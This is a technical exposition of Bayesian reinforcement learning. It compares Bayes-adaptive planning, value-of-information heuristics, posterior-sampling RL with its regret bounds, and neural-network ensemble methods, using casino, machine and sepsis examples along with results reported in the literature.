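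An action can be worth trying for what the agent learns from it, even if its average reward is lower than another action's. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives an example with two options and a discount factor of 0.95. One option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability whose posterior is Beta(17, 19), so its average reward is 0.47. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the uncertain option first, because it can continue if the results are good and switch to the safe option if they are poor. The advantage in this example is less than 1% of the total value.

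### How many states can the agent reach?

Suppose the agent starts in a known state and follows a fixed sequence of actions. The first transition can lead to any of S states, and each outcome adds one to a different count, so there are S possible enlarged states. Each of these can lead to S more, so there are up to S² after two steps and up to S^t after t steps.

Valdettaro and Faisal's sepsis problem has 752 states, so a single sequence of three treatments can lead to about 425 million enlarged states. A planner has to compare many such sequences.

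S^t is an upper limit because different routes can produce the same counts. For example, the routes 1→1→2→1→1 and 1→2→1→1→1 use the same four transitions in a different order and end in the same state. Guez and colleagues tried merging such routes in their search method but found it made little difference.

### The casino player with a memory

In the casino where the table either always wins or always loses, the best fixed policy is worth 1.34 on average.

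A player with a memory should play once and leave after a loss. At a winning table, this is worth −1 + 9.9 = 8.90. At a losing table, the player pays for one more visit before leaving, so the value is −1 − 0.99 = −1.99. The average is 3.455. A player who knew the type of table in advance would play at a winning one and leave a losing one immediately, for an average of 3.95.

The enlarged state is more useful when θ, the probability of losing, has a uniform prior. After k losses in a row, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, 1) and the chance of winning the next play is 1/(k + 2). The value of being at the table is

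V(k) = −1 + max{ 0, 0.99 × [10/(k + 2) + (k + 1)/(k + 2) × V(k + 1)] }

where the zero is the value of leaving. After nine losses, the chance of winning is 1 in 11. The expected prize from another play is 10/11, and so is the expected cost of having to pay for another visit, so the player may as well leave. Working backwards from there gives V(0) = 5.95.

| Player | θ is 0 or 1 | θ is uniform |
|---|---|---|
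| Best fixed policy | 1.34 | 5.31 |
| Best adaptive policy | 3.46 | 5.95 |
| Knows θ in advance | 3.95 | 6.44 |

The gap between the first two rows is the value of adapting, which is about 2.12 in the first casino and 0.64 in the second. The gap between the last two rows is the value of perfect information to a player who can already adapt, which is about 0.5 in both casinos. In the first casino, this player avoids one visit to a losing table by having perfect information. A player restricted to fixed policies would gain 2.61 from it there.

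A Bayes-optimal player may never discover the truth. If θ is 0.8, the table is worth playing until the player wins, but there is a 13% chance that the player loses nine times in a row and leaves for good. Giving up is still the right decision given the prior and the results so far, because further tests would on average cost more than they are worth.

### The same objective with more policies to choose from

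Bayes-adaptive planning starts from the same posterior as the earlier method of choosing a fixed policy, and it maximises the same posterior expected value. The only change is that it allows more policies. Every fixed policy is also an adaptive policy that happens to ignore its history, so

best fixed value ≤ best adaptive value ≤ average value with the model known

The second inequality holds because an agent that knows the model can do at least as well in every sampled MDP.

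The larger set of policies also removes the need to randomise. In the casino, the enlarged state includes the number of losses. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Planning is now difficult because of the number of states.

### Two ways to approximate the solution

BEETLE, an algorithm by Poupart and colleagues, does its planning before deployment. It works backwards from the final step, where the value is zero. Each earlier step multiplies the later value by unknown transition probabilities and adds rewards, so the value of any plan is a polynomial in those probabilities. The best value for a given set of counts is the highest posterior average among these polynomials. The number of terms can grow by a factor of S with every step, so BEETLE approximates each polynomial using a small, fixed set of simpler ones. It also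 computes the best action only for a sample of the states and counts the agent might reach, and relies on the polynomials to generalise to the rest.

Guez and colleagues' algorithm, BAMCP, plans during deployment and only for the agent's current situation. It simulates many possible futures and stores them in a tree that branches with every action and outcome. For each simulation, it draws one model from the posterior and uses it throughout. At each point in the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / N_a), where Q is the average return so far after that action, N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, N_a is the number that then took the action, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search also try actions it has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average return, observes what happens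 and plans again.

BAMCP works without updating the posterior during a simulation, as the casino example shows. Half of the simulations draw the winning table, but none of those returns to the table after a play. Every simulation that reaches a second visit therefore uses the losing table, so the averages stored there are correct for a player who has just lost. In general, among simulations that produce a given history, the models occur in the same proportions as in the posterior after that history. Guez and colleagues use this to prove that BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows.

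How well the two algorithms work depends on how much is unknown. Poupart and colleagues tested BEETLE on a five-state chain problem, where an agent that knows the model earns a total reward of 3,677 over 1,000 steps. BEETLE earned 3,650 with one unknown probability and 3,648 with two. When it knew nothing about the transitions, which left 40 unknown parameters, BEETLE earned only 1,754, while an agent that solved the mean model again after every step earned 3,078. A poor approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy can therefore earn less than a method that doesn't plan to learn.

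BAMCP works better with many unknowns because it ignores situations that the agent is unlikely to reach. In a maze with 264 states, its total reward over 20,000 steps averaged 965, compared with 818 for the best of six other methods. It ran 35 times faster when it drew each row of a model only when a simulation needed it, instead of drawing the whole model at the start. Its main weakness is that a good plan that looks poor at first can mislead the search for a long time.

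### Estimating what an action could teach

Dearden and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, which estimates the value of information for one action at a time:

1. Draw a set of models from the posterior and solve each one. This gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a once and then acting optimally, in every model.
2. Average Q(s, a) over the models and find the actions with the best and second-best averages.
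3. For each action and each model, calculate how much the agent would gain by learning that the action's true value is the one in that model. For the action with the best average, the gain is the amount by which its true value falls below the second-best average. For any other action, it is the amount by which its true value exceeds the best average. If learning the value would not change the choice, the gain is zero.
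4. Average the gains to get the action's value of perfect information, or VPI. Take the action with the highest sum of average value and VPI.

In the first casino, the value of playing is 8.90 in one model and −1.99 in the other, averaging 3.455. Leaving is worth −1 in both. Learning that the table always loses would save the player 0.99, so the VPI of playing is half that, 0.495. This equals the value of perfect information in the earlier comparison because one play reveals everything about this table.

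Most actions reveal less, and the method can then overvalue them. Suppose the owner can sell the machine for 3.2 as long as it still runs. Under the Beta(4, 2) posterior, the average Q for keeping the machine another period is about 3.30 and the VPI is about 0.37, so the method recommends keeping it. But the Bayes-optimal decision is to sell, because keeping the machine is worth only 3.00. The solved models assume that the owner knows θ and can sell an unreliable machine in the next period. In reality, the owner usually finds out that a machine is unreliable when it breaks, and by then it is worthless.

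The method can also undervalue exploration when an agent needs several actions in a row to learn anything useful. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted and call the full value of information the most challenging direction for future work. Even so, their agents learned faster than a standard method in a 56-state maze with a trap that carried a large penalty. Solving every model from scratch worked best but took about ten times as much computation as adjusting the old solutions after each step.

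An even simpler approach solves the mean model with a bonus of β / (1 + φ₀(s, a)) added to the reward, where β is a constant. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience of taking action a in state s. When Guez and colleagues tested this approach, they had to choose a different β for each problem. The approach came within 1% of BAMCP on a nine-state problem but earned 185 in the maze where BAMCP earned 965.

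### Is the best policy from a fixed dataset adaptive?

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that adaptation matters for policies trained on a fixed dataset as well as for agents that learn from scratch. They prove that the policy with the highest posterior expected value is in general adaptive, and that the best policy based only on the current state can be far worse.

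Ghosh and colleagues' proof uses a corridor with its entrance in the middle and n steps to either end. Only one end has an exit, and the agent, which should reach it in as few steps as possible, cannot tell from the data which end that is. An adaptive agent walks to one end and turns back if there is no exit, which takes n steps half the time and 3n otherwise, for an average of 2n. A fixed policy cannot do this, because it must use the same action probabilities in a square before and after the agent has visited the end. The proof shows that any fixed policy needs at least n²/2 steps on average. With n = 20, the adaptive agent averages 40 steps and a fixed policy needs at least 200. A policy that steps left or right with equal probability would take about 1,200.

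They also give a more realistic example, in which an agent has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked. A photograph indicates which door is open. A ship might mean one door and a truck another. The agent learned to read photographs from a limited set of examples, so it sometimes misreads them. A deterministic fixed policy that misreads the photograph will push at the same locked door until time runs out. An adaptive policy treats the locked door as evidence and tries another. In experiments, the trained adaptive policy also learned to save time by checking nearby doors first, instead of always starting with the most probable one.

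The theorem does not give the size of the benefit in a given problem. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, Ghosh and colleagues' adaptive policy solved 31% after training on 200 mazes, compared with 23% for a cautious fixed policy. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%. Gains were minor on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and the researchers suggest that those datasets rarely leave several distinct explanations open.

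Sometimes adapting has no benefit. Suppose the machine's owner can sell it for 2.7 now or in any later period while it still runs. After one survival, the posterior expected value of keeping it rises from 3.00 to 3.33, and further survivals raise it more. The best adaptive policy is therefore the same as the best fixed one, because each survival strengthens the case for keeping the machine and the owner can't sell it after it fails.

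### Training policies to adapt

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper from September 2026, argues that training on fixed datasets should explicitly aim for adaptability when policies will keep improving after deployment, as many language models and robots now do. It proposes that training produce an "adaptive policy prior", a policy with memory, some tendency to explore, and the ability to correct its mistakes.

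The main argument for Bayes-adaptive planning is that it can find good actions that are rare in the data. Cautious training methods give these actions a probability close to zero. If one of them is the best action, the agent will almost never try it, so further training after deployment may take a very long time to discover that it is best. A Bayesian agent instead treats an untested action as uncertain, and tries it when the expected benefit of finding out is greater than the expected loss.

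The paper accepts two arguments for caution. First, value estimates for actions outside the data tend to be too high, and without caution an agent may favor actions because of these errors. (The paper suggests that long simulated trajectories, as in a recent method called NEUBAY, can also control the errors.) Second, caution fits the safety requirements of high-stakes applications. The paper concludes that even an adaptive policy may need some caution, provided that the agent keeps enough flexibility to change its behavior.

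Evidence for the proposal is still limited. Most tests have used simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, or small modifications of existing tasks. The paper therefore calls for benchmarks that measure an agent's total reward over several episodes, so that a policy gets credit for improving.

### When a policy cannot adapt

All of these arguments assume that the agent will see the results of its actions in time to use them, but often it won't. The AI Clinician's reward, for example, depends on 90-day survival, which is known only long after the average patient has left intensive care. A hospital that treats one such patient a day would treat about 90 before it had the first result. It could learn sooner from changes during each stay, but it would not learn from them who later dies at home.

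A second problem is that many people receive a treatment only once, so what doctors learn from the outcome can help only other patients. In the machine example, the owner gains nothing from watching the machine for another period. But suppose the owner has a second machine with the same θ and can wait for the first machine's result before deciding whether to sell the second for 2.7. If the first breaks, the expected value of keeping the second falls to 2.33, so the owner should sell it, which gains 0.37. The first machine breaks with probability 1/3, so the observation is worth about 0.12. In medicine, one patient would bear the risk of an experiment and others would receive the benefit, and adding up rewards over patients does not settle whether that is fair.

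Some adaptive policies can be approved before they are used. For example, a regulator could read and approve "play, and leave after nine losses" before anyone enters the casino. BEETLE also fixes its whole policy before deployment, and only the counts change afterwards. But a regulator would find it harder to approve a policy that covers billions of possible tables of counts, since nobody could inspect them all. BAMCP is harder still to approve, because it computes each decision only when it is needed. A hospital that wants both learning and oversight could use a fixed policy for a year, analyse the new data and submit a revised policy for approval.

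The most serious concern is that exploration may do harm. As with fixed policies, large enough penalties can discourage harmful exploration if the posterior is sound. If every loss in the first casino cost the player an extra 10, the best adaptive policy would be to leave without playing. But with a uniform prior over the 752 sepsis states, an adaptive policy would learn from deaths far too slowly. Guez and colleagues also found that BAMCP collected less reward when they gave it the wrong prior, even in a harmless grid problem.

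One response is to state some requirements as rules instead of rewards. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write the agent's task in a formal language for instructions such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C". A computer translates the instruction into a small diagram that tracks how much of the task is complete. The enlarged state then consists of the physical state, the posterior and the position in the diagram.

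An adapted version of BAMCP searches over a larger state that includes which goals have been completed. It was tested on a slippery 10 × 10 grid, on a task with three goals in a fixed order. After 75 training episodes, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, while the original BAMCP, which could not keep track of completed goals while planning, succeeded 7.8% of the time. A method that did not learn a model reached 99.5% but needed 125 episodes.

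The rules did not prevent violations during learning, and on a task with a forbidden area, the agent broke the rule an average of 21.5 times in 40 training episodes. Hau and Abate then added a check before each action. If the learned model gave too high a probability of entering the forbidden area at the next step, the agent took its second-best action instead. This reduced the average by about 13%, to 18.7 violations. The check relies on the model the agent is still learning, so it protects least in places the agent has not yet explored.

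## Posterior-sampling reinforcement learning: one sampled model per episode

In posterior-sampling reinforcement learning (PSRL), the agent draws one MDP from the posterior and follows that MDP's optimal policy for a whole episode. It then updates its counts and draws again. The agent keeps learning without planning for what it will learn, so PSRL takes far less computation than Bayes-adaptive planning.

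The name can be confusing because "posterior sampling" has two meanings. To evaluate a fixed policy, an analyst draws many models and averages the policy's value over them. A PSRL agent instead draws a single model and uses it to decide how to act, without averaging.

### The algorithm

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method for tasks that consist of repeated episodes. In each episode, the agent takes four steps:

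1. Draw one complete model from the posterior.
2. Find the optimal policy for that model, for example by value iteration.
3. Follow that policy until the episode ends.
4. Add the observed transitions to the counts.

The idea extends Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Strens called his version "Bayesian DP", for dynamic programming. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) renamed it "posterior sampling for reinforcement learning" because the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

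Strens's main innovation was to keep the same sampled model for a whole episode, so the agent explores in a consistent direction. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, give an example where this is important. An agent starts at one end of a chain of N states and must go right at each of N steps to earn anything on average. An agent that picked a direction at random at every step would need about a million episodes to cross a chain of 20 states once. A PSRL agent that draws a model with a high reward at the far end heads there for the whole episode.

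If a task has no natural episodes, the agent can draw a new model after a set number of steps. Strens suggests basing this number on how far ahead the agent needs to plan.

Strens tested the method on the five-state chain that Poupart and colleagues later used to test BEETLE. His agent earned a total reward of 3,158 in its first 1,000 steps. BEETLE earned far less when it started with no knowledge of the transitions, but Strens's agent had the advantage of a prior that assumed each action leads to few states. In steps 7,001 to 8,000, his agent earned 3,643, almost as much as an agent given the true model.

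In a maze with 264 states, Strens's agent at first did worse than a simpler method that usually took the action that looked best and sometimes took the one it had tried least. In the first 20,000 steps, Strens's agent earned a reward of 750, while the simpler method earned 1,508. By the eighth block of 20,000 steps, Strens's agent was slightly ahead, with 1,864 against 1,856.

### Choosing policies by their probability of being optimal

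A policy's probability of being optimal is the total posterior probability of the models in which it is the best policy. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, define this formally and note that calculating it can take a lot of computation. A PSRL agent doesn't need to calculate it, because drawing one model from the posterior and solving it selects each policy with exactly its probability of being optimal. For example, if a policy is best in models that have 30% of the posterior probability, the agent has a 30% chance of selecting it.

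As data accumulate, the agent explores less. Suppose a firm regularly receives new machines of the make in the earlier example, and can keep each one or sell it for 2.7. With three survivals in four records, selling has a 53% probability of being optimal, so a firm using PSRL sells 53% of the time. With 30 survivals in 40, it sells 27% of the time, and with 300 in 400, only 1%.

The policy most likely to be optimal need not have the highest average value. With four records, selling is more likely to be optimal, but keeping the machine is worth 3.00 on average. PSRL averages about 2.84, 0.16 less than always keeping the machine. Selling also provides no new data, so in this example the firm gains nothing by choosing at random.

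A policy can have the highest average value yet have no chance of being optimal. In Valdettaro and Faisal's casino, the best fixed policy plays with probability 0.69. A player who knew the type of table would either always play or never play, so a PSRL player would never choose 0.69.

### One draw in the casino

Suppose a PSRL player enters the casino where every play wins or every play loses, with equal odds. The player draws one type of table from the posterior, and the draw has an even chance of being wrong. There are four equally likely cases:

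| True table | Sampled table | Policy | Value with no time limit | Value with a limit of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | Always play | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| Wins | Loses | Leave | −1 | −1 |
| Loses | Wins | Always play | −100 | −9.56 |
| Loses | Loses | Leave | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | −23.3 | −0.7 |

With no time limit, the player would do much better by leaving at once, which is worth −1. Almost all the loss comes from keeping to a wrong draw, although the same commitment helps an agent cross a long chain. A player who tossed a new coin on every visit to decide whether to play would average 0.98.

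The method aims for a low total loss over many episodes, so this result does not refute it. With a limit of ten steps, playing even once reveals the type of table, and the player makes no mistakes in later episodes. If the player leaves at once, they learn nothing and have to sample a model again in the next episode.

Compared with a player who knows the table, the PSRL player loses an average of 4.6 in the first episode, and this average loss halves with each later episode, so the total never exceeds about 9.2. A player who repeats the best fixed policy loses about 2.6 in every episode and has lost more in total than the PSRL player by the end of the fourth.

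If the first episode never ends, no later episodes can make up for the loss from a bad sampled model. PSRL therefore needs either episodes that end or a rule for abandoning such a model.

### Bayesian and worst-case regret

Regret measures this total loss. If M is the true MDP and μ_k is the policy in episode k, the regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ over k of [V*(M) − V(μ_k, M)]

where V*(M) is the highest value that any policy can achieve in M, and V(μ_k, M) is the value of μ_k in M. A worst-case bound limits the regret in every MDP of some class. Bayesian regret is the average regret when M is drawn from the prior. A worst-case bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret for any prior over that class, but low Bayesian regret does not rule out very high regret in particular MDPs.

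Suppose the player's prior gives winning tables a probability of only 1%. At a winning table, the player would leave an average of 99 times before first playing and lose 9.90 each time, for a total regret of 980. The Bayesian regret would be only about 18, because this prior treats winning tables as rare. If most tables in the real casino were winners, 18 would greatly understate the player's average regret. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a 2026 survey, likewise warns that PSRL's Bayesian guarantee does not rule out slow learning in individual MDPs.

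### How the Bayesian bounds improved

Let each episode have H steps, so that T = HK is the total number of steps. Osband and colleagues proved that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most of order

H S √(AT log(SAT))

for rewards between 0 and 1. This was one of the first guarantees for a method that does not rely on optimism. It holds for any prior, provided that the true MDP is drawn from that prior.

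The proof uses the fact that the true MDP M and the sampled one M_k have the same distribution, given the data before episode k. Their optimal values therefore have the same average, which gives

E[V*(M) − V(μ_k, M)] = E[V(μ_k, M_k) − V(μ_k, M)]

The left side involves the unknown optimal policy, while the right side compares the value of one known policy in two models. In the casino's first ten-step episode, the chosen policy averages 3.95 in the sampled model and −0.7 in the true one, and the difference of 4.6 is the regret. A large difference means that the policy visits states the agent knows little about, so following it produces data that will reduce the error.

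Osband and Van Roy reduced the factor of S to √S for priors with independent Dirichlet rows. Their bound, with an explicit constant, is

10 H √(SAT log(4SAT))

The newer proof limits only the error in the average value of the next state, which is what affects the policy, whereas the earlier proof limited the total error in each row. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the factor of H could also fall to √H. In September 2026, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* proved that plain PSRL achieves the minimax rate, the best leading rate that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. The result still concerns Bayesian regret, but it holds for any prior, including one in which all the rows and rewards are correlated.

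Osband and Van Roy also compared PSRL with optimistic algorithms, which consider a set of plausible MDPs and follow the policy with the highest value in any of them. Many of these algorithms build the set row by row, so every row can be unrealistically favourable at once. In rectangular robust MDPs, every row can be unrealistically unfavourable at once. In tests on chains of N states, with N up to 100, the number of episodes needed to learn grew roughly as N³ for PSRL and N⁵ for UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm. PSRL found the best policy in every run, even though the chains were much harder than typical draws from its uniform prior.

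### Adding optimism for a worst-case guarantee

*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had proved a worst-case regret bound for plain PSRL by October 2026. The existing worst-case guarantees are for variants that draw several versions of each row and use the most favourable one. Strens suggested a similar approach in 2000, but warned that combining several models might make exploration less consistent.

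Agrawal and Jia analysed a variant of this kind in 2017, for tasks without episodes. The number of draws it needed per row grew with the number of states. Tiapkin and colleagues note that a mistake in the proof made the regret bound first announced for it too low by a factor of √S.

Tiapkin and colleagues' own algorithm, OPSRL, needs only a logarithmic number of draws. For a problem with 752 states, 25 actions, 20 steps and 1,000 episodes, a guarantee that holds with 90% probability requires 276 draws per row. The algorithm also divides the posterior counts by a constant, which widens the distribution and makes a favourable draw more likely. With high probability, its regret in any MDP is at most of order √(H³SAK), plus a term that grows logarithmically with K. The leading term matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when transition probabilities can differ between steps.

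### Results from 2026 for other goals

An agent may have a period to experiment before it must recommend one final policy. Losses during that period don't count, and an algorithm with low regret can be a poor choice. Such an algorithm may avoid an action with bad results even when that action is the only reliable way to reach states the agent needs to learn about.

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) presents PIPS, an algorithm that uses posterior draws to test the current best policy. PIPS draws models from a widened posterior until it finds one in which a different policy is optimal. It then explores where this model differs most from the observed frequencies. If it finds no such model within a set number of draws, it stops and recommends the current policy.

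Let δ be the acceptable probability of recommending the wrong policy. As δ approaches zero, the expected number of episodes is at most

Γ⁻¹ log(1/δ)

plus a smaller term, and no algorithm can improve on this leading term. Γ is the average evidence that the best exploration policy collects per episode against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. If Γ is 0.01, the leading term is about 300 episodes for δ = 5% and 461 for δ = 1%. The posterior probability that another policy is optimal also shrinks at the fastest possible rate, roughly e^(−Γt) after t episodes. These results require a unique optimal policy and normally distributed rewards, and they apply to finding the exact optimum rather than a nearly optimal policy. They do not show how large the smaller term is at ordinary values of δ.

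Boone and colleagues return to regret, but look at its growth in one particular MDP. Their algorithm, π₀-PSRL, draws one model per episode to decide whether to explore. If the best policy for the sampled model is inferior under the observed frequencies, the agent explores with a fixed policy π₀. Otherwise, it follows the policy that is best under the observed frequencies. Over many episodes, the regret grows no faster than

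C log K

where C is the value lost in each exploration episode, divided by the evidence that such an episode provides against the hardest alternative to rule out. If exploring costs 2 per episode and provides 0.1 units of evidence, C is 20. This leading term is 138 after 1,000 episodes and 276 after a million. The proof assumes a unique optimal policy, rewards of 0 or 1, uniform priors, and a π₀ that has some chance of trying every action in every state. The algorithm also needs a small amount of forced exploration. Boone and colleagues have not shown how to choose the best π₀, and their result does not cover plain PSRL.

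In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, with no discounting and no time limit. A bad policy may never reach the goal, much like the player who stays at a losing table forever. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, prove that an optimistic variant has regret of order

B√(SAK) + BS²A

with high probability, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the optimal policy's expected cost from any state, and the algorithm needs to know it. The leading term matches the best possible rate, whereas the bound for an earlier version without optimism was larger by a factor of √S. Some policy must be certain to reach the goal, and any policy that can fail to reach it must have an infinite expected cost from some state. The main theorem covers strictly positive costs, and an extension covers costs of zero.

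Xu and colleagues' algorithm draws new models whenever the count for any state-action pair has more than doubled, even in the middle of an episode. In the casino, this rule would make the player draw new models after the first loss and then leave. The average value of the first episode would rise from −23.3 to about 1.23, even with no time limit.

### Why these guarantees do not certify a policy from fixed data

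PSRL's guarantees do not apply to a policy computed once from a small dataset, because a regret bound limits the total loss of an agent that continues to learn. Dividing the bound by the number of episodes gives a limit on the average loss per episode, which can be low even when the loss in the first episode is high.

The bounds are also very loose for small datasets. With rewards between 0 and 1, total regret over T steps can never exceed T. For a problem with 752 states, 25 actions and 20 steps per episode, Osband and Van Roy's explicit bound is higher than T until about 26 billion steps, or 1.3 billion patients at one episode per patient.

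The proofs also depend on the agent collecting its own data. If a PSRL agent overrates an action, it tends to take that action, and the results correct the mistake. An analyst with a fixed dataset can't correct mistakes this way, because drawing again from the posterior adds no records for a treatment that has only five. Using the policy on patients would reveal that a treatment was overrated, but only after the mistake had affected them.

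The guarantee for PIPS concerns a final recommendation, but it applies to an algorithm that selects which data to collect and continues until the evidence is strong enough. An analyst whose dataset is already complete cannot do either.

For a single decision, following the policy from one sampled model is also a mistake, because a policy picked at random can't have a higher posterior expected value than the best of the policies that might be picked. The analyst should instead compare policies across many sampled models.

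### Compared with Bayes-adaptive planning

PSRL is an adaptive policy because its choices depend on past observations. *Inferential Induction* (2020) defines the Bayes-optimal value as the highest value any adaptive policy can achieve, so PSRL cannot do better than an exact Bayes-adaptive plan for the same prior and total-reward objective.

In the repeated ten-step casino, a Bayes-adaptive player plays once and leaves after a loss. Its total expected regret is about 0.5, compared with 9.2 for PSRL.

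A PSRL agent also never pays for information alone. Suppose a clerk will reveal the type of table for 0.10. The Bayes-adaptive player buys the answer because it saves 0.495 on average. The PSRL player treats the sampled table as the true one, so the answer seems to have no value.

In return, PSRL needs far less computation than a Bayes-adaptive planner, which would soon have too many enlarged states to solve exactly. With 752 states, 25 actions and 20 steps, solving one sampled model takes about 283 million multiplications per episode, which a modern computer can do easily.

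The table compares PSRL with Bayes-adaptive planning and with choosing a fixed policy by its posterior expected value:

| | Fixed policy | Bayes-adaptive planning | PSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Existing records only | Existing records and each new transition | Existing records, with new transitions added after each episode |
| Allowed policies | Depend on the current state and never change | May depend on everything observed | Stay the same during an episode and can change between episodes |
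| Models drawn | Many for each policy | None for an exact solution; one per simulation in BAMCP | One per episode |
| Objective | Highest posterior expected value of one policy | Highest posterior expected value, including the benefits of learning | Low total regret over many episodes |
| Guarantee | Best average value among fixed policies, if the prior is right and the optimisation exact | Best average value among all policies, if the prior is right and the solution exact | Bounds on Bayesian regret; worst-case bounds only for modified versions |
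| Cost | One set of linear equations per model for each policy; finding the best policy can be NP-hard | Up to S^t enlarged states after t steps of a fixed sequence of actions | Solving one ordinary MDP per episode |

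## Ensembles of learned models in place of a Dirichlet posterior

Every method described so far starts by counting how often an action led from one state to another. Counting stops working when the state is a set of continuous measurements, because the same state almost never occurs twice. In that case, researchers usually train several neural networks to predict the next state and treat each network as if it were sampled from a posterior.

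### Why counts fail

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot often used as a test problem, has a state of 17 numbers and an action of six. In a dataset of a million transitions, almost every state-action pair appears only once. A policy that moves a joint slightly differently reaches a pair that isn't in the data, where the Dirichlet posterior equals the prior. Dividing each of the 17 state numbers into ten ranges would let states recur, but it would create 10¹⁷ cells, and a million transitions could cover at most one in 100 billion of them.

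A neural network avoids this problem by sharing information between similar states. It takes a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state, usually a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each component of the state. Researchers train it by maximum likelihood, so a single network is the continuous counterpart of the maximum-likelihood model and does not represent epistemic uncertainty.

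An ensemble consists of several such networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where records are plentiful and to disagree elsewhere. The usual approximation to the posterior gives each of the N networks probability 1/N.

### What an ensemble gives up

When a new transition is observed, the analyst can update a Dirichlet posterior exactly by adding one to a count. An ensemble has no exact update, so the analyst has to train the networks further, and the retrained networks are not guaranteed to be spread out as Bayes's rule requires.

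An ensemble's prior is also hard to see, because it is implicit in the networks' structure, starting weights and training, whereas a Dirichlet prior is a list of pseudo-counts open to inspection and dispute. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show how much the structure can matter. They trained models with and without layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In long simulations, the 95th-percentile error exploded in 16 of 18 tests without layer normalisation and in none with it. Because the data were the same, the difference came from an assumption built into the network.

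Finally, a small number of members cannot represent a full distribution. Suppose the true posterior gives a 5% probability to models in which a policy fails badly. Even if the members were drawn independently from that posterior, an ensemble of ten would have a 60% chance of containing no such model. With 100 members, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

### A bandit with an untried arm

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), looks for the policy with the highest average return over the ensemble. The policy has a memory of everything observed in the current episode, because the best policy for this objective generally adapts to those observations. Most competing methods are more cautious, and many subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models' predictions differ.

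A two-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs, shows the difference. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of this arm and none of the other. After training, the ensemble members' disagreement was about ten times as large for the untried arm as for the other.

With a large enough penalty, the agent always chooses the familiar arm, however good the unknown arm is. The agent without a penalty tries the unknown arm and then settles on whichever seems better. Ni and colleagues tested both agents over episodes of 100 pulls, varying the unknown arm's chance of reward from 1% to 99%. The agent without a penalty did slightly worse when the unknown arm was the worse of the two and much better when it was the better one.

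The agent can gain more from trying an unfamiliar arm than it risks losing, because it can stop if the arm does badly. The familiar arm would give a total reward of 50 over the episode. If the unfamiliar arm gives a reward 1% of the time, ten trial pulls reduce that total by an average of 4.9. If it gives a reward 99% of the time, using it for the whole episode increases the total by an average of 49.

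However, none of the 1,000 records is about the untried arm, so the agent's beliefs about it come entirely from the implicit prior. If all the networks happened to start with low predictions for that arm, the agent might avoid exploring it. The test also included good and bad arms in similar numbers, whereas an option that competent experts never use is more often bad.

### Why NEUBAY simulates hundreds of steps

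In larger problems, NEUBAY trains its policy on simulated experience. Each simulation starts from a recorded state and its history, draws one member of the ensemble and keeps it until the simulation ends. After H steps, the estimated value of the first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × Q

where r₁ to r_H are the simulated rewards and Q is a neural network's estimate of everything that follows. Q tends to be too high, because the policy seeks out actions whose values the network has overestimated. A penalty for disagreement would normally keep this in check.

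NEUBAY relies on long simulations instead, which reduce the weight on Q. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. But small errors in the predicted states accumulate, so NEUBAY ends a simulation when the ensemble members disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Q then estimates the rest of the value, with no penalty for stopping.

Most of these simulations could run for 64 to 512 steps, whereas similar methods typically use 1 to 20. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, the simulations lasted only about 1 to 10 steps. The value estimates became far too high, and the policy scored 5 or less on 16 datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

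### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robot tasks: walking and running (locomotion), handling objects with a robotic hand (Adroit), and guiding a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze). D4RL and NeoRL are standard collections of such datasets. NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet reported on seven of the 33, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. In each group as a whole, a cautious method had a higher average:

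| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

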